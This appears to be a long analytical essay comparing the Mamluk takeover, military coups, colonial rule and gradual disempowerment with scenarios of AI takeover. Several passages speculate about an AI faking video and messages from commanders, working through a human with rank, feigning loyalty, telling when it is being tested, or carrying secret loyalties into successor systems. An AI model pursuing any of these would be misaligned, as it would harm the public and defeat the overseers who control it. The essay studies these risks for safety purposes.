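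Egypt had other armed forces besides the mamluks who killed Turanshah. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) follows the career of Husam al-Din, a freeborn commander who was running Cairo during the crusade. He had probably led elite regiments that did not include the Bahriyya. He had a chance to claim the throne after the murder but did not take it. He went on to serve the new government and helped it recover the port of Damietta from the French and collect Louis's ransom. El-Merheb argues that the war and Louis's captivity gave the mamluks repeated opportunities to present themselves as protectors of the country. The surviving account of Husam al-Din's restraint is sympathetic to him, because he was a friend and the main informant of Ibn Wasil, the principal Arabic historian of these events.

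Lev also distrusts Ibn Wasil's claim that the Bahriyya and another group of mamluks prevented defeat at al-Mansura. No other source confirms it, and some of the men Ibn Wasil credited looked after the sultan's wardrobe. Lev thinks Ibn Wasil was trying to show that Turanshah was unfit to rule and that the mamluks were al-Salih's true heirs. Lev describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed. If he is right, ending the dynasty in Egypt took much less than a perfectly united army. A few armed men with access to Turanshah killed him, and the people who might have avenged him decided not to.

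### How the regime lasted

The new rulers soon turned on each other. Someone tried to kill Aybak within about a year. Aqtay, who led the Bahriyya, died in 1254 in a struggle to hold on to power. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed and was killed for it. Qutuz, one of Aybak's mamluks, took the throne and beat the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in 1260. Baybars, who had been al-Salih's mamluk, then conspired against Qutuz and replaced him.

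*al-Mamluk Takeover* counts 47 Mamluk sultans before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, with an average reign of 5.7 years. Beaumont (2004) quotes the nineteenth-century historian Stanley Lane-Poole, who wrote that rival amirs killed most of them. Yet for more than two and a half centuries, nobody inside Egypt took power from the military elite as a whole. Its members fought over who should be sultan, but they shared an interest in keeping the army in charge.

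The essay attributes this to a closed system in which former slaves bought and trained the next generation of slaves, and only those slaves could join the elite. Yosef finds many exceptions to this ideal. The sultan Qalawun's family held the throne for most of the period from 1279 to 1382, though powerful amirs often controlled the later sultans. Favoured mamluks married into the family while young, and could then have their own relatives brought to Egypt and made amirs on arrival. Qawsun, one of the most powerful men of the fourteenth century, was already an adult when he was formally sold to the sultan, and he was proud of having skipped the training. Most mamluks never had such privileges, and Yosef thinks that only the favoured few belonged to the elite.

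The Ayyubids had designed their military household so that it could not become a hereditary ruling class. The rule against inheritance weakened after 1250, when the soldiers it was meant to restrain became the ones who enforced it and could change it.

### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI

*al-Mamluk Takeover* presents this history as an early failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the paper is a joke. It compares the Mamluks' lack of heirs to a chatbot's limited memory, and a footnote tells readers to go outside if they conclude that using AI agents is like owning slave-soldiers. But it also makes a serious argument. The Mamluks were selected and trained to be loyal, served well for years, gained more responsibility because they were good at their work, and then struck during a succession crisis in the middle of a war. They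 needed to be better soldiers than anyone else available and to act together at the decisive moment, but they did not need to be far more intelligent than their masters.

The essay overstates how careless the Ayyubids were. It says that they took no precautions, but it also describes two, the bar on sons and the return of land. Lev's examples show rulers watching their mamluks closely. In 1227 al-Salih's father arrested ten amirs of a corps that his own father had created, because he suspected that they would side with his brother. In 1230 he was alarmed again, this time by his son's purchases of mamluks. Rulers usually thought that the danger came from other men's mamluks, so they got rid of those mamluks and bought new ones. The new corps learned from each purge what to expect when its own master died.

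A reader who commented on the essay raised a different problem. The Mamluks had practical reasons to look after the society they ruled, the reader pointed out, while AI systems that could do all the work would not need people and would have to care about them for some other reason. This is a good objection to the essay's cheerful ending, which describes Cairo under the Mamluks as one of the largest and richest cities of the medieval world and raises the question of whether people could be as lucky again. Mamluk amirs lived on the taxes of Egyptian farmers, so they needed those farmers alive whether or not they cared about them.

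Another reader asked whether an AI elite would consist of one big system or many smaller ones. The Mamluks had to train large numbers of men because one man can do only so much. If many AI systems took power and fought each other as the amirs did, people might be harmed whichever system won. A third reader drew on the historian Peter Turchin, who attributes the regime's stability to how it recruited. Because the Mamluks controlled how many slaves they bought, they did not produce more would-be leaders than posts, and the regime survived even the Black Death. The reader thought an AI regime could control its numbers in the same way and might be just as hard to remove from within. The reader also expected rich people to use AI for their own ends for a long time before a takeover by AI itself looked plausible.

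The comparison is closest on trust. A ruler who wants capable soldiers has to give them weapons, command and access to the palace, all of which they can use against him. People would take the same risk if they handed military and economic systems to AI, as Bales expects. Past good service is only partial evidence of what a servant will do when circumstances change. Al-Salih's mamluks, apart from those who had deserted earlier, served him until he died, and within six months they had killed his son.

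It is less clear that an AI system would have the same motive. Mamluks already feared prison and wanted land, as people ordinarily do, and their training tried to tie those wishes to one man. Training does much more to determine what an AI system wants, if it wants anything, and it may or may not make the system averse to being replaced. The essay treats Turanshah's threat as equivalent to a threat to shut an AI down, but the comparison holds only if the system minds being shut down or has a goal it could not achieve afterwards. Developers can also run the same system thousands of times in staged situations to see how it behaves, which the sultans could not do with their guards. This advantage is smaller if the system can tell when it is being tested.

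The gap in capability was also small. Mamluks were better trained than other soldiers in Egypt, but they were not smarter, and their enemies could learn to fight as they did. They were also subject to the same religion and courts as the people they governed. Their history is little help in predicting what happens when the gap is very wide, but it is better evidence that soldiers who already hold the weapons can take power without a wide gap.

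For most Egyptians, the Mamluk takeover in 1250 replaced one military household they had not chosen, the Ayyubids, with another. An AI takeover in a democracy would take away a share in government that people already have, so the Egyptians' experience may make such a takeover look milder than it would be.

### A coup as a coordination game

The death of Turanshah explains how a few soldiers can remove a ruler, but not why the rest of an army lets them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh addresses this in *Seizing Power: The Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2014), a study of why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. He built a database of the known attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on both sides of several coups.

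*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) compares Singh's answer with two older ones, which Singh found fitted poorly. The first treats a coup as a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. But both sides want to govern the country afterwards and don't want to ruin it in a civil war, so they are reluctant to use all the force they have. The second treats a coup as a kind of election among officers, who back the side they agree with. But most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their politics had little to do with their choice, and that they wanted to be on the winning side for their own sake and that of the soldiers under them.

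Singh therefore models a coup as a coordination game. He uses a standard example called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening in different places, but each would rather go along with the other's choice than go out alone. Officers may similarly disagree about who should govern, but nearly all of them would rather end up on the same side than shoot at each other. The game has two stable outcomes, one where everybody backs the coup and one where everybody backs the government. The outcome depends on what officers expect the others to do.

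Some simple arithmetic shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose that an officer gains W if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses L if he joins one that fails. Staying out costs him nothing in either case. If he puts the probability of success at p, the average value of joining is:

pW − (1 − p)L

An officer can expect to gain from joining a coup only if its chance of success, p, is greater than L/(W + L), where W is what he gains if it succeeds and L is what he loses if it fails. Suppose success would bring him a promotion, a gain of 1, and failure a long prison term, a loss of 4. He then needs a chance of success above 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. If he thinks the chance is 70 per cent, he stays in barracks, even though he expects the coup to succeed and would be glad if it did. If he thinks it is 90 per cent, he joins.

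Suppose there are ten such officers and the coup will succeed if most of them take part. All ten will join if each expects the others to join, and all will stay out if each expects the others to stay out, so the same officers with the same weapons can succeed or fail depending on what they expect of each other. Citizens who might revolt face the same problem, but a coup may need only ten people with tanks.

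In practice, staying out of a coup is usually risky too. A new government may punish officers who opposed it, and the old one may reward those who stood by it. If a loyal officer loses 4 when the coup succeeds and gains 1 when it fails, his choice becomes symmetrical, and the threshold for joining drops from 0.8 to 0.5. He backs whichever side he thinks is more likely to win, which is close to how Singh's officers described themselves. Plotters therefore benefit from making neutrality dangerous.

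Political belief still affects this calculation. An officer who hates the government gains more from its fall, so his W is larger and he will join a coup that is less likely to succeed. If W and L are both 4 and there is no penalty for staying out, his threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.8. A few committed people with low thresholds can start a coup, and more cautious officers may join once they see it succeeding.

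### Why plotters seize the broadcaster

A plotter who understands this will try to change what officers believe before trying to defeat them. Singh described the method in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers’ Handbook*, a radio interview about the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016. The plotters take over the main television and radio stations, shut down the ones they are not using, and announce that they have won. The claim is usually premature, but it comes true if unit commanders believe it, because they will then support the new leaders and suppress anyone who resists.

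Everybody should hear the announcement at the same time, because an officer who gets a private message that the coup is winning still doesn't know what his colleagues have heard. If he hears it on the national station, he knows that they have heard it too, and that they know he has. Singh thinks Twitter is worse for this purpose because it spreads information privately. The Friday sermons of 1250 served the same purpose as a broadcast, since a whole congregation heard the new ruler's name together.

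The content of the announcement also matters. Singh says that plotters waste their time explaining why their cause is just. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he says that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war, so a competent plotter claims the support of the entire military and presents resistance as minor and futile. A general who shows his face is more convincing than an anonymous statement, because people assume he would not risk his life unless he expected to win. In Turkey, the plotters had a newsreader deliver their statement, and nobody could tell who was in charge.

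Governments can use the same method. When soldiers tried to seize power in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose them. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, and the senior commanders were on their side. Yeltsin's supporters spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

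Singh's theory explains some puzzling facts about coups. Strong plotters shed little blood because nobody wants to fight for a side that has visibly lost, while weaker plotters use more violence to compensate. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers because generals can summon other commanders, control what those commanders hear and make the outcome look settled.

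Some of his critics think he overstates how much the message matters. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that Turkey's plotters took over a newspaper, CNN Türk and the state broadcaster and still lost. In a 1967 attempt in Ghana, she adds, the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. She also suggests that causation may run the other way, with plotters able to seize a station and sound convincing because the army already regards the government as illegitimate.

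Orbach adds two cases from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In Germany on 20 July 1944, many officers wavered while they thought Hitler might be dead. Once the radio announced he was alive, even some supporters of the plot deserted it. The plotters kept saying the whole army was with them, but nobody could believe that soldiers raised on Nazi ideology would turn against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers seized much of the city centre and seemed at first to be gaining support. Then the emperor ordered the army to put them down. After that, hardly anyone of importance could back them, because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine.

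These cases count against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but they fit the coordination game quite well. An officer in Tokyo only had to think that most other officers revered the emperor, even if he didn't himself. An officer estimates p partly from shared beliefs about who has the right to command, and those beliefs limit what a broadcast can make him believe. This is close to Hume's view that governments rest on opinion. The theory may explain too much, though. If we decide that a plot's message was poor whenever the plot fails, the quality of the message can't help us predict the result.

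The advice about seizing radio stations is out of date. In the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook *Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak, a leading proponent of the battle theory, says that plotters can no longer expect much from seizing "the radio station", since even a very small country may have a dozen. When plotters tried to overthrow Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, he addressed the country through a phone held up to a television camera, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach concludes that each side in a modern coup will have to convince people that it is winning without being able to silence the other.

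Many channels are harder for an AI to seize than one. But a system that could produce convincing video of a general, answer thousands of worried officers individually and fake messages from their colleagues could change their estimates without seizing a station. It would still lack the public certainty that a single broadcast provided, and officers who knew that such fakes were possible might believe nothing until they had spoken to someone in person. This confusion could hurt a government that needed to rally its forces, but it could equally hurt the plotters, since an officer with a threshold of 0.8 stays in barracks when he is unsure.

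### Chile in 1973 and the chain of command

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the 1973 Chilean coup as the historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover. On 11 September that year, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, his coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36 per cent in 1970, but this did not stop the armed forces from turning against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands.

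Chin takes the coup to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, and that people may find this hard to prevent and reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AI system might organise something similar remotely, and that a takeover would be even harder to prevent if it left few signs beforehand and moved faster than people could respond.

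Allende's vote had grown but was still less than half, so the election result did not show that the country was united behind him. Even a majority of voters would not have controlled any troops. Singh's finding that civilians rarely affect the outcome of a coup, unless they have influence over officers, fits Chile better than Turkey. The dictatorship's record also shows that a government can be dangerous long after the fighting for power is over. A quick seizure with few casualties, which Singh treats as a sign of strong plotters, is little guide to how they will treat the people they govern.

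Chin's precedent fits poorly in one respect, because Chin describes a sudden takeover as the work of a single AI agent, while a coup depends on many people deciding to cooperate. The Chilean plotters had to bring in other commanders, and anyone they approached could have given them away. A single system would not have this problem among its own parts, but it would as soon as it needed human help. A group of AI systems would need to coordinate, and judging how well they can do that requires evidence about AI agents rather than the Chilean case.

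An AI system would also start without rank. Soldiers obey a general because they expect other soldiers to obey him, and nobody has that expectation about a piece of software. The junior officers in Tokyo had more than a thousand armed men, but Orbach describes them as almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. An AI trying to take command of a human army would be in a weaker position than they were. It would probably have to work through a person with rank, or pass off its orders as his. Shajar al-Durr and her allies did something like this for a while in 1249, when they ran Egypt in the name of a sultan who was already dead.

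Military automation would change the risk of a coup more than an AI's eloquence would. Officers often stay in barracks because they doubt a coup will succeed and fear losing their careers or going to prison. These doubts would protect the government less if drones and computer networks carried out any order with the right credentials, because whoever held the credentials, human or AI, could use the equipment without persuading anyone. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve an order, or by building systems that refuse illegal ones, though a system that can refuse orders must itself be trustworthy.

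Plotters in a coup take over an army that somebody else has recruited, armed and trained to obey, whereas the conquistadors had to assemble one before they could take an empire. Turanshah's killers did not have to defeat the regiments of Egypt, and Chile's generals did not have to build a police force before they could govern. In both cases, most of the forces that kept the new rulers in power had served the old ones, so the plotters needed only enough of their own to seize command.

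## Ruling minorities: British India and Saint-Domingue

A group that seizes a government must then keep power, often over people who vastly outnumber it. The British held India for generations. French planters in Saint-Domingue, the Caribbean colony that became Haiti, were far less outnumbered but lost the colony within thirteen years of the first uprising. The outcomes differed mostly because of who was willing to work and fight for the rulers.

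### Why a majority stays quiet

Gaetano Mosca (1858–1941), an Italian political scientist, argued that minorities can rule because they are organised. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he says that each member of an unorganised majority faces the whole of the organised minority alone. A hundred men acting together will beat a thousand acting separately, because they can deal with the thousand one by one. The hundred also find it easier to agree because there are fewer of them. Mosca concludes that the larger a country is, the smaller the share of its people who govern it, and the harder it is for the rest to organise against them.

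Ruling groups do fall, so Mosca went too far in calling this kind of rule inevitable. He also doesn't explain in this passage why a majority that has been passive for decades might act together within a few weeks. The economist Timur Kuran offers an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People who dislike their government hide their feelings while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. As a result, nobody knows how many others feel the same way.

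In his model, each person has a private view, x, which runs from 0 (fully for the government) to 1 (fully for the opposition). He expects some share of the population, S, to side openly with the opposition. He will do the same if:

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the rewards for publicly backing the opposition and the government, such as company and protection, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public stand gets closer to his private view. In the simplest case, each reward equals that side's share of support and N(x) is just x, so the condition reduces to x > 1 − S. A man whose private view is 0.7 clearly prefers the opposition, but he keeps quiet until he expects more than 30 per cent of people to publicly oppose the government.

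Kuran leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of the formula because one person's stand hardly affects the result. Even someone who would gain a great deal from a revolution therefore has little reason to go first.

A change in one person's willingness to protest can therefore bring out a whole town. Suppose that one person in a town of a hundred will protest whatever the others do. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the last, who will join once ninety-nine are. Only the first person protests. If the second becomes willing to join a single protester, the third will then join, then the fourth, and so on until the whole town is protesting, even though the other ninety-nine people are no more willing to protest than before.

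Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed, and in December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him after his French visa expired. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applies the theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe, where people had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. In an interview with Persuasion, he cites the Arab Spring as another surprise.

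Nobody can use the theory to predict which quiet country will have a revolution next, because people's thresholds for joining one can't be observed beforehand. Kuran accepts this and predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people. He also warns that they look inevitable afterwards, when people express their grievances openly. That is a good reason to be careful in interpreting the revolts of 1857 in India and 1791 in Saint-Domingue, since historians know how both ended.

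### British India around 1900

The 1901 census counted about 294 million people in India, which then included Burma and the territories of the Indian princes. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had roughly a thousand members, nearly all of them British. Britain kept about 75,000 of its own soldiers in the country, alongside about 150,000 Indian soldiers under British officers. With families, merchants and railway staff, the European population came to about 170,000. India had around 1,700 people for every European and nearly 4,000 for every British soldier.

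A British district officer might be responsible for a million people. Indian clerks kept his records, Indian officials assessed and collected the land tax, and Indian constables made the arrests. Indian taxpayers paid for this administration and for the British regiments.

More than five hundred princes ruled a fifth of the population. They gave up control of their foreign relations and accepted a British representative at court, and in return they kept their thrones and incomes. A prince who joined a revolt would have risked all this for a new government that might have no place for him. Soldiers and clerks also collaborated in British rule. They had less to lose than the princes, but they too would have risked steady pay and often a pension.

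Mosca's point about size fits India well. Its people spoke many languages and belonged to different religions and castes, and a discontented weaver in Madras shared no organisation with a discontented farmer in Punjab. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, was still mainly an annual meeting of lawyers and other professionals asking for reforms.

The British also had an advantage in capability, with railways, telegraphs, modern artillery and a navy that could bring more troops. But Indian soldiers could use most of these too. Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, describes a comparable case in Egypt, where peasants had a reputation for meekness until the ruler Mehemet Ali put them into Turkish and Albanian regiments and they became good soldiers. Mosca took this as evidence that military courage comes from training and surroundings rather than ancestry. The British could make an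 excellent army out of Indian recruits for the same reason, and the recruits could use what they learned against the British.

### The rebellion of 1857

In 1857 the East India Company still governed India on Britain's behalf. The country had about 45,000 European soldiers and more than 200,000 Indian ones, who served in separate armies based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay.

Soldiers in the Bengal Army had several complaints. Many of the soldiers came from Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed the year before. Then a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. Soldiers had to bite the cartridges open, so the rumour offended Hindus and Muslims at the same time and gave men with different grievances a shared one.

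At Meerut, north-east of Delhi, 85 cavalrymen refused the cartridges on parade in April. On 9 May their commander had them shackled in front of the whole garrison. He meant to frighten the other Indian soldiers, but he also let each of them see how the rest reacted. The next day the Indian regiments mutinied, killed a number of Europeans and marched on Delhi, where they persuaded the elderly Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, to let them fight in his name. Over the following months most regiments of the Bengal Army either mutinied or were disarmed by British commanders who expected them to mutiny. British rule collapsed across much of the Ganges plain.

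This is roughly what Kuran's model predicts. He gives people different weights, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. When soldiers changed sides, civilians who had kept quiet could see the government weaken and the opposition grow stronger. Landlords and villagers in many districts joined the opposition.

But the revolt did not spread to the rest of the army. The Madras and Bombay troops mostly obeyed orders, and most of the princes either helped the British or waited. Many rebels rallied around Bahadur Shah, but he alienated Sikhs, whose community had a long history of conflict with the Mughals. The Bengal Army had also helped the British conquer Punjab less than ten years earlier, so many Punjabis were glad to fight it. They and Gurkhas from Nepal made up a large part of the force that retook Delhi in September. Reinforcements arrived by sea,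 including troops on their way to a war in China, and by the end of 1858 organised resistance was nearly over.

The British were therefore in much the same position as Cortés, with local allies who had their own quarrel with the enemy and ships the enemy could not stop. If the other two armies and Punjab had joined the revolt, Britain would have had to reconquer most of India from the coast. It might have succeeded, but Parliament might not have been willing to fund so large a war.

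Afterwards the British government took over from the Company. It promised to respect the princes' treaties and stopped annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir. It also raised the British share of the army from under a fifth to about a third, kept nearly all the artillery in British hands and recruited more heavily from the groups that had stayed loyal. Some of these changes were concessions to people whose help the British needed, and others made it harder for those people to withdraw their help together.

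### Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1804

In 1789 Saint-Domingue had about 500,000 enslaved people and between 30,000 and 40,000 whites, a ratio of roughly 14 to one, compared with 1,700 to one in India. It also had nearly 30,000 free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves. The colony produced much of the sugar and coffee that Europeans consumed, and the work killed people so quickly that planters bought tens of thousands of new captives from Africa every year.

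The rising began in August 1791 on the northern plain, where large plantations were close together and many had a hundred or more workers living side by side. Each plantation had drivers, enslaved men who directed the field gangs and were treated better. Drivers and coachmen could travel between estates with less suspicion than other slaves, and they used religious gatherings and days off to plan. They were the planters' nearest equivalent to the Indian soldiers and clerks, and many of them led the revolt.

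The plot leaked when some conspirators lit a fire several days early and prisoners revealed the plan under questioning, but the planters did not take it seriously enough. Once the uprising started, each burning estate was visible from the next, so people who had been unsure could see that others had already acted. Within weeks, tens of thousands had joined and hundreds of plantations were in ruins. Many rebels were born in Africa and had been captured in wars there, so some already knew how to fight with muskets and in small bands.

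The whites were badly divided. The French Revolution had set royalists against republicans and rich planters against poorer whites, and some planters wanted to govern the colony without Paris. The whites had also made enemies of the free people of colour, who had long served in the militia and in the force that hunted runaway slaves. When Vincent Ogé, a wealthy man of colour, led an armed revolt for political rights in 1790, the colonial authorities executed him. The planters lost the cooperation of a group that owned property and also had reason to fear a slave revolt.

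The colonial assembly also missed a chance to split the rebels. Late in 1791, some rebel leaders offered to send most of their followers back to the plantations in return for an amnesty, freedom for a limited number of leaders and some better conditions. The assembly refused. The followers might not have gone back, but the refusal gave the leaders even less reason to stop fighting.

From 1793 outside powers made the rebels stronger. Spain and Britain were at war with France, and both wanted the colony. Spain recruited rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became the best general on the island. The French commissioners also needed soldiers, and they abolished slavery in the colony in 1793 partly to recruit them. Toussaint switched to the French side in 1794, after the government in Paris confirmed abolition. By 1801 he controlled the whole island.

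Napoleon sent a large army to retake Saint-Domingue in 1802. Several Black generals at first submitted and fought for the French. They turned against the French when news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its Caribbean colonies. Yellow fever killed most of the French soldiers, and when war with Britain resumed in 1803, the British navy cut off their supplies. Saint-Domingue declared independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804.

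Disease had helped the invaders in Mexico and Peru, but in Saint-Domingue it helped the rebels, and the French could not keep ships coming as Cortés could. It is hard to say how much yellow fever contributed to the rebels' success. They had destroyed slavery in the colony before Napoleon's army landed, so the fever better explains why France failed to reconquer Haiti than why the planters lost it.

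Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the new ruler, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French whites. The new state was less free than the rebels had hoped. Toussaint had used soldiers to force former slaves back to plantation work, and his successors did the same. In Mosca's terms, the new rulers were another organised minority. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments so often repress even their own supporters because they remember how quickly the last government fell.

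### How far dependence protects the ruled

In both colonies the rulers needed the people they ruled, and this gave those people some power. The Indian soldiers who rebelled in 1857 failed to expel the British, but the British treated princes and religious customs more carefully afterwards. In Saint-Domingue, the French commissioners ended slavery in 1793, though the colony existed to profit from it, because they had no other way to find enough soldiers.

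The protection was often poor, though. Saint-Domingue's planters depended entirely on enslaved labour and still worked people to death, because they could buy replacements. In India, millions died in the famines of the late nineteenth century under a government funded by Indian taxes. A ruler can need a workforce without needing any particular worker to survive, and starving farmers have little power to bargain. A ruler's dependence gives people power when they can withhold their help together and are hard to replace.

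Machines that could do the same work would make everyone replaceable at once. Two arguments about AI are based on this, one about a few people deliberately seizing power and the other about a slow change that nobody plans.

### Rulers with AI workers and soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out instructions, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. These people have sometimes refused to obey illegal or unethical orders, which has been an important check on power. If AI systems and robots could do all this work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might be able to rule with no human supporters.

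This would not be an AI takeover, but the same human refusals stand in the way of both.

A small group might take power in several ways. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and their designers might never settle what the robots should do when his orders break the law. An AI company's chief executive could have the company's systems build a secret loyalty into their successors, and an army might test those successors, find nothing wrong, and use them to run its weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into other people's military robots.

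Strikes and civil disobedience would have little effect on a government that could replace the strikers. The winners could also do without their allies, which neither the viceroys of India nor the sultans of Egypt could do. For physical work, the report cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and might eventually cost less than $1 an hour.

All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and two of the three main dangers also require governments and armies to deploy it widely. Forethought replies that an army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. That is true, but those battalions won because the rest of the army decided not to fight them. In a half-automated army, human officers would still make that decision, and a president backed only by robots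 might seem less certain to win than one backed by generals.

AI soldiers might also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Most of Chile's armed forces obeyed orders in the 1973 coup. One proposal is for developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Its proponents admit that this is difficult, because people disagree about what the law is during a constitutional crisis. Much therefore depends on who writes the rules and who can change them later. A single change to a widely used system could alter the behaviour of all its copies, whereas the many people in a human army each have to be persuaded.

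Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI capabilities, because different groups could keep each other in check. It expects access to narrow as costs rise and companies hold back their most dangerous systems, though this forecast could be wrong. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The British also divided their Indian army after 1857, but they did so to stop soldiers from combining against the government, whereas these measures would stop a ruler from turning all of an automated army against the public.

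A more basic objection is that a ruler who replaced people with AI would then depend on the AI, perhaps on a single system that he did not fully understand. The paper acknowledges that someone might stage a coup with systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and that those systems might later take power for themselves. Al-Salih took a similar risk with his mamluks. This danger might deter a cautious plotter, but it is much less reassuring for the public, who would lose control whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

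### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them to function, which is partly why institutions often serve human preferences, according to *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken.

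A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, it would have more reason to look after the companies. This change in incentives could happen even if nobody intended harm and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Mosca thought ruling classes decline when the services they provide stop mattering, as when Venetian nobles no longer commanded the galleys or when Rome's aristocracy was no longer the only source of army officers. Ordinary citizens in a democracy are not a ruling class in his sense, but they also get influence from the services they provide, and they could lose it if those services stopped mattering.

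Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing most people's work. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services but very little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so its government has never stopped depending on them entirely, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Similarly, Britain and the United States stopped drafting young men in the 1960s and 1970s without taking away their votes, but both countries still needed these men's labour and taxes.

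These cases are evidence against the idea that rights disappear as soon as a state needs people a little less, but they don't show what happens when it hardly needs them at all. Citizens who saw the change coming could use the votes they still had to secure a share of the income from AI. That would protect their living standards for as long as the people or systems in charge kept respecting the law.

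Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquests, questions whether a gradual loss of power would be bad. In a comment on the version of the paper that Kulveit (2025) posted to the EA Forum, he points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. He suggests that peaceful human disempowerment could also be good from an impartial ethical perspective, which would not favour human control simply because it is human.

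Aristocrats lost influence to other people, many of whom had been badly governed. Where the change was peaceful, aristocrats usually kept their property and legal rights. They could also take up the new professions replacing their old role. If AI did every job better, people would have no such role to move into. So whether the comparison holds depends on what kind of beings gain the power that people lose, and whether those beings still have any reason to treat people well. Barnett's argument is strongest if AI systems have interests that matter morally and would use their power decently, and anyone who doubts either point has much less reason to accept it.

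## Working-age adults, children and the retired

Retired people are already in the position everyone might be in if AI did every job. They produce little that anyone pays for, and they would lose a fight with working-age adults, who fill the armies and police forces and so hold nearly all the hard power in any country. Yet retired people keep their houses and savings. Working-age adults hold the same power over children but use it very differently, managing children's property and deciding where they live and how they spend the day.

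### Children, who outgrow the gap

A child cannot vote, make most binding contracts or leave home without permission. The common law also entitled parents to their children's earnings. In 1938 the American film star Jackie Coogan sued his mother and stepfather because they had spent most of the millions he made as a boy. He recovered only about $126,000. California then passed a law that let courts set aside part of a child performer's pay.

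Most parents treat their children much better than the law requires because they love them. That affection protects other people's children less well. British mill owners employed very young children, and Parliament did not bar those under nine from most textile mills until 1833.

Adult control over children is also temporary. The law usually ends it at a set age, without requiring children to prove their competence to a more capable person. People whom officials judged to be permanently less capable fared worse. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them in institutions for people whom doctors had labelled "feeble-minded".

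People living under far more capable AI systems would be like children who never grow up. Their main protection would be affection, which evolution gave to human parents and which developers would have to train into an AI. For now, people are more like the parents, because they own and direct systems that become more capable every year. Like parents who expect to need help in old age, they have some reason to think about how the relationship will look when it reverses.

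### Why the young leave the old alone

In the United States, people aged 70 and over make up roughly an eighth of the population and own about 30% of household wealth. Younger adults have several reasons not to take that wealth, and some of these reasons would apply to AI better than others.

Affection is one reason working-age adults don't take the property of the retired. Most people don't want to see their own parents ruined, and many expect to inherit from them. AI systems might care about people too, if training went well. If they cared reliably, no further argument about property would be needed. But their caring depends on training, so it can't reassure someone who doubts that training will work.

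Younger adults also expect to grow old. A man of 30 who votes to confiscate the savings of everyone over 70 could lose his own savings when he reaches that age. This may be the strongest reason younger adults don't take from the retired. It does not apply directly to AI, because an AI system will never become an elderly human, though it could become an outdated AI system.

Working-age adults would also find it hard to organise the theft. They would have to agree on an age limit and on how to divide the proceeds, while judges, bank staff and police officers went on applying the existing law. Anyone who started alone would be committing burglary. A large number of AI systems with different owners and goals might face the same difficulty, but copies of a single system might not.

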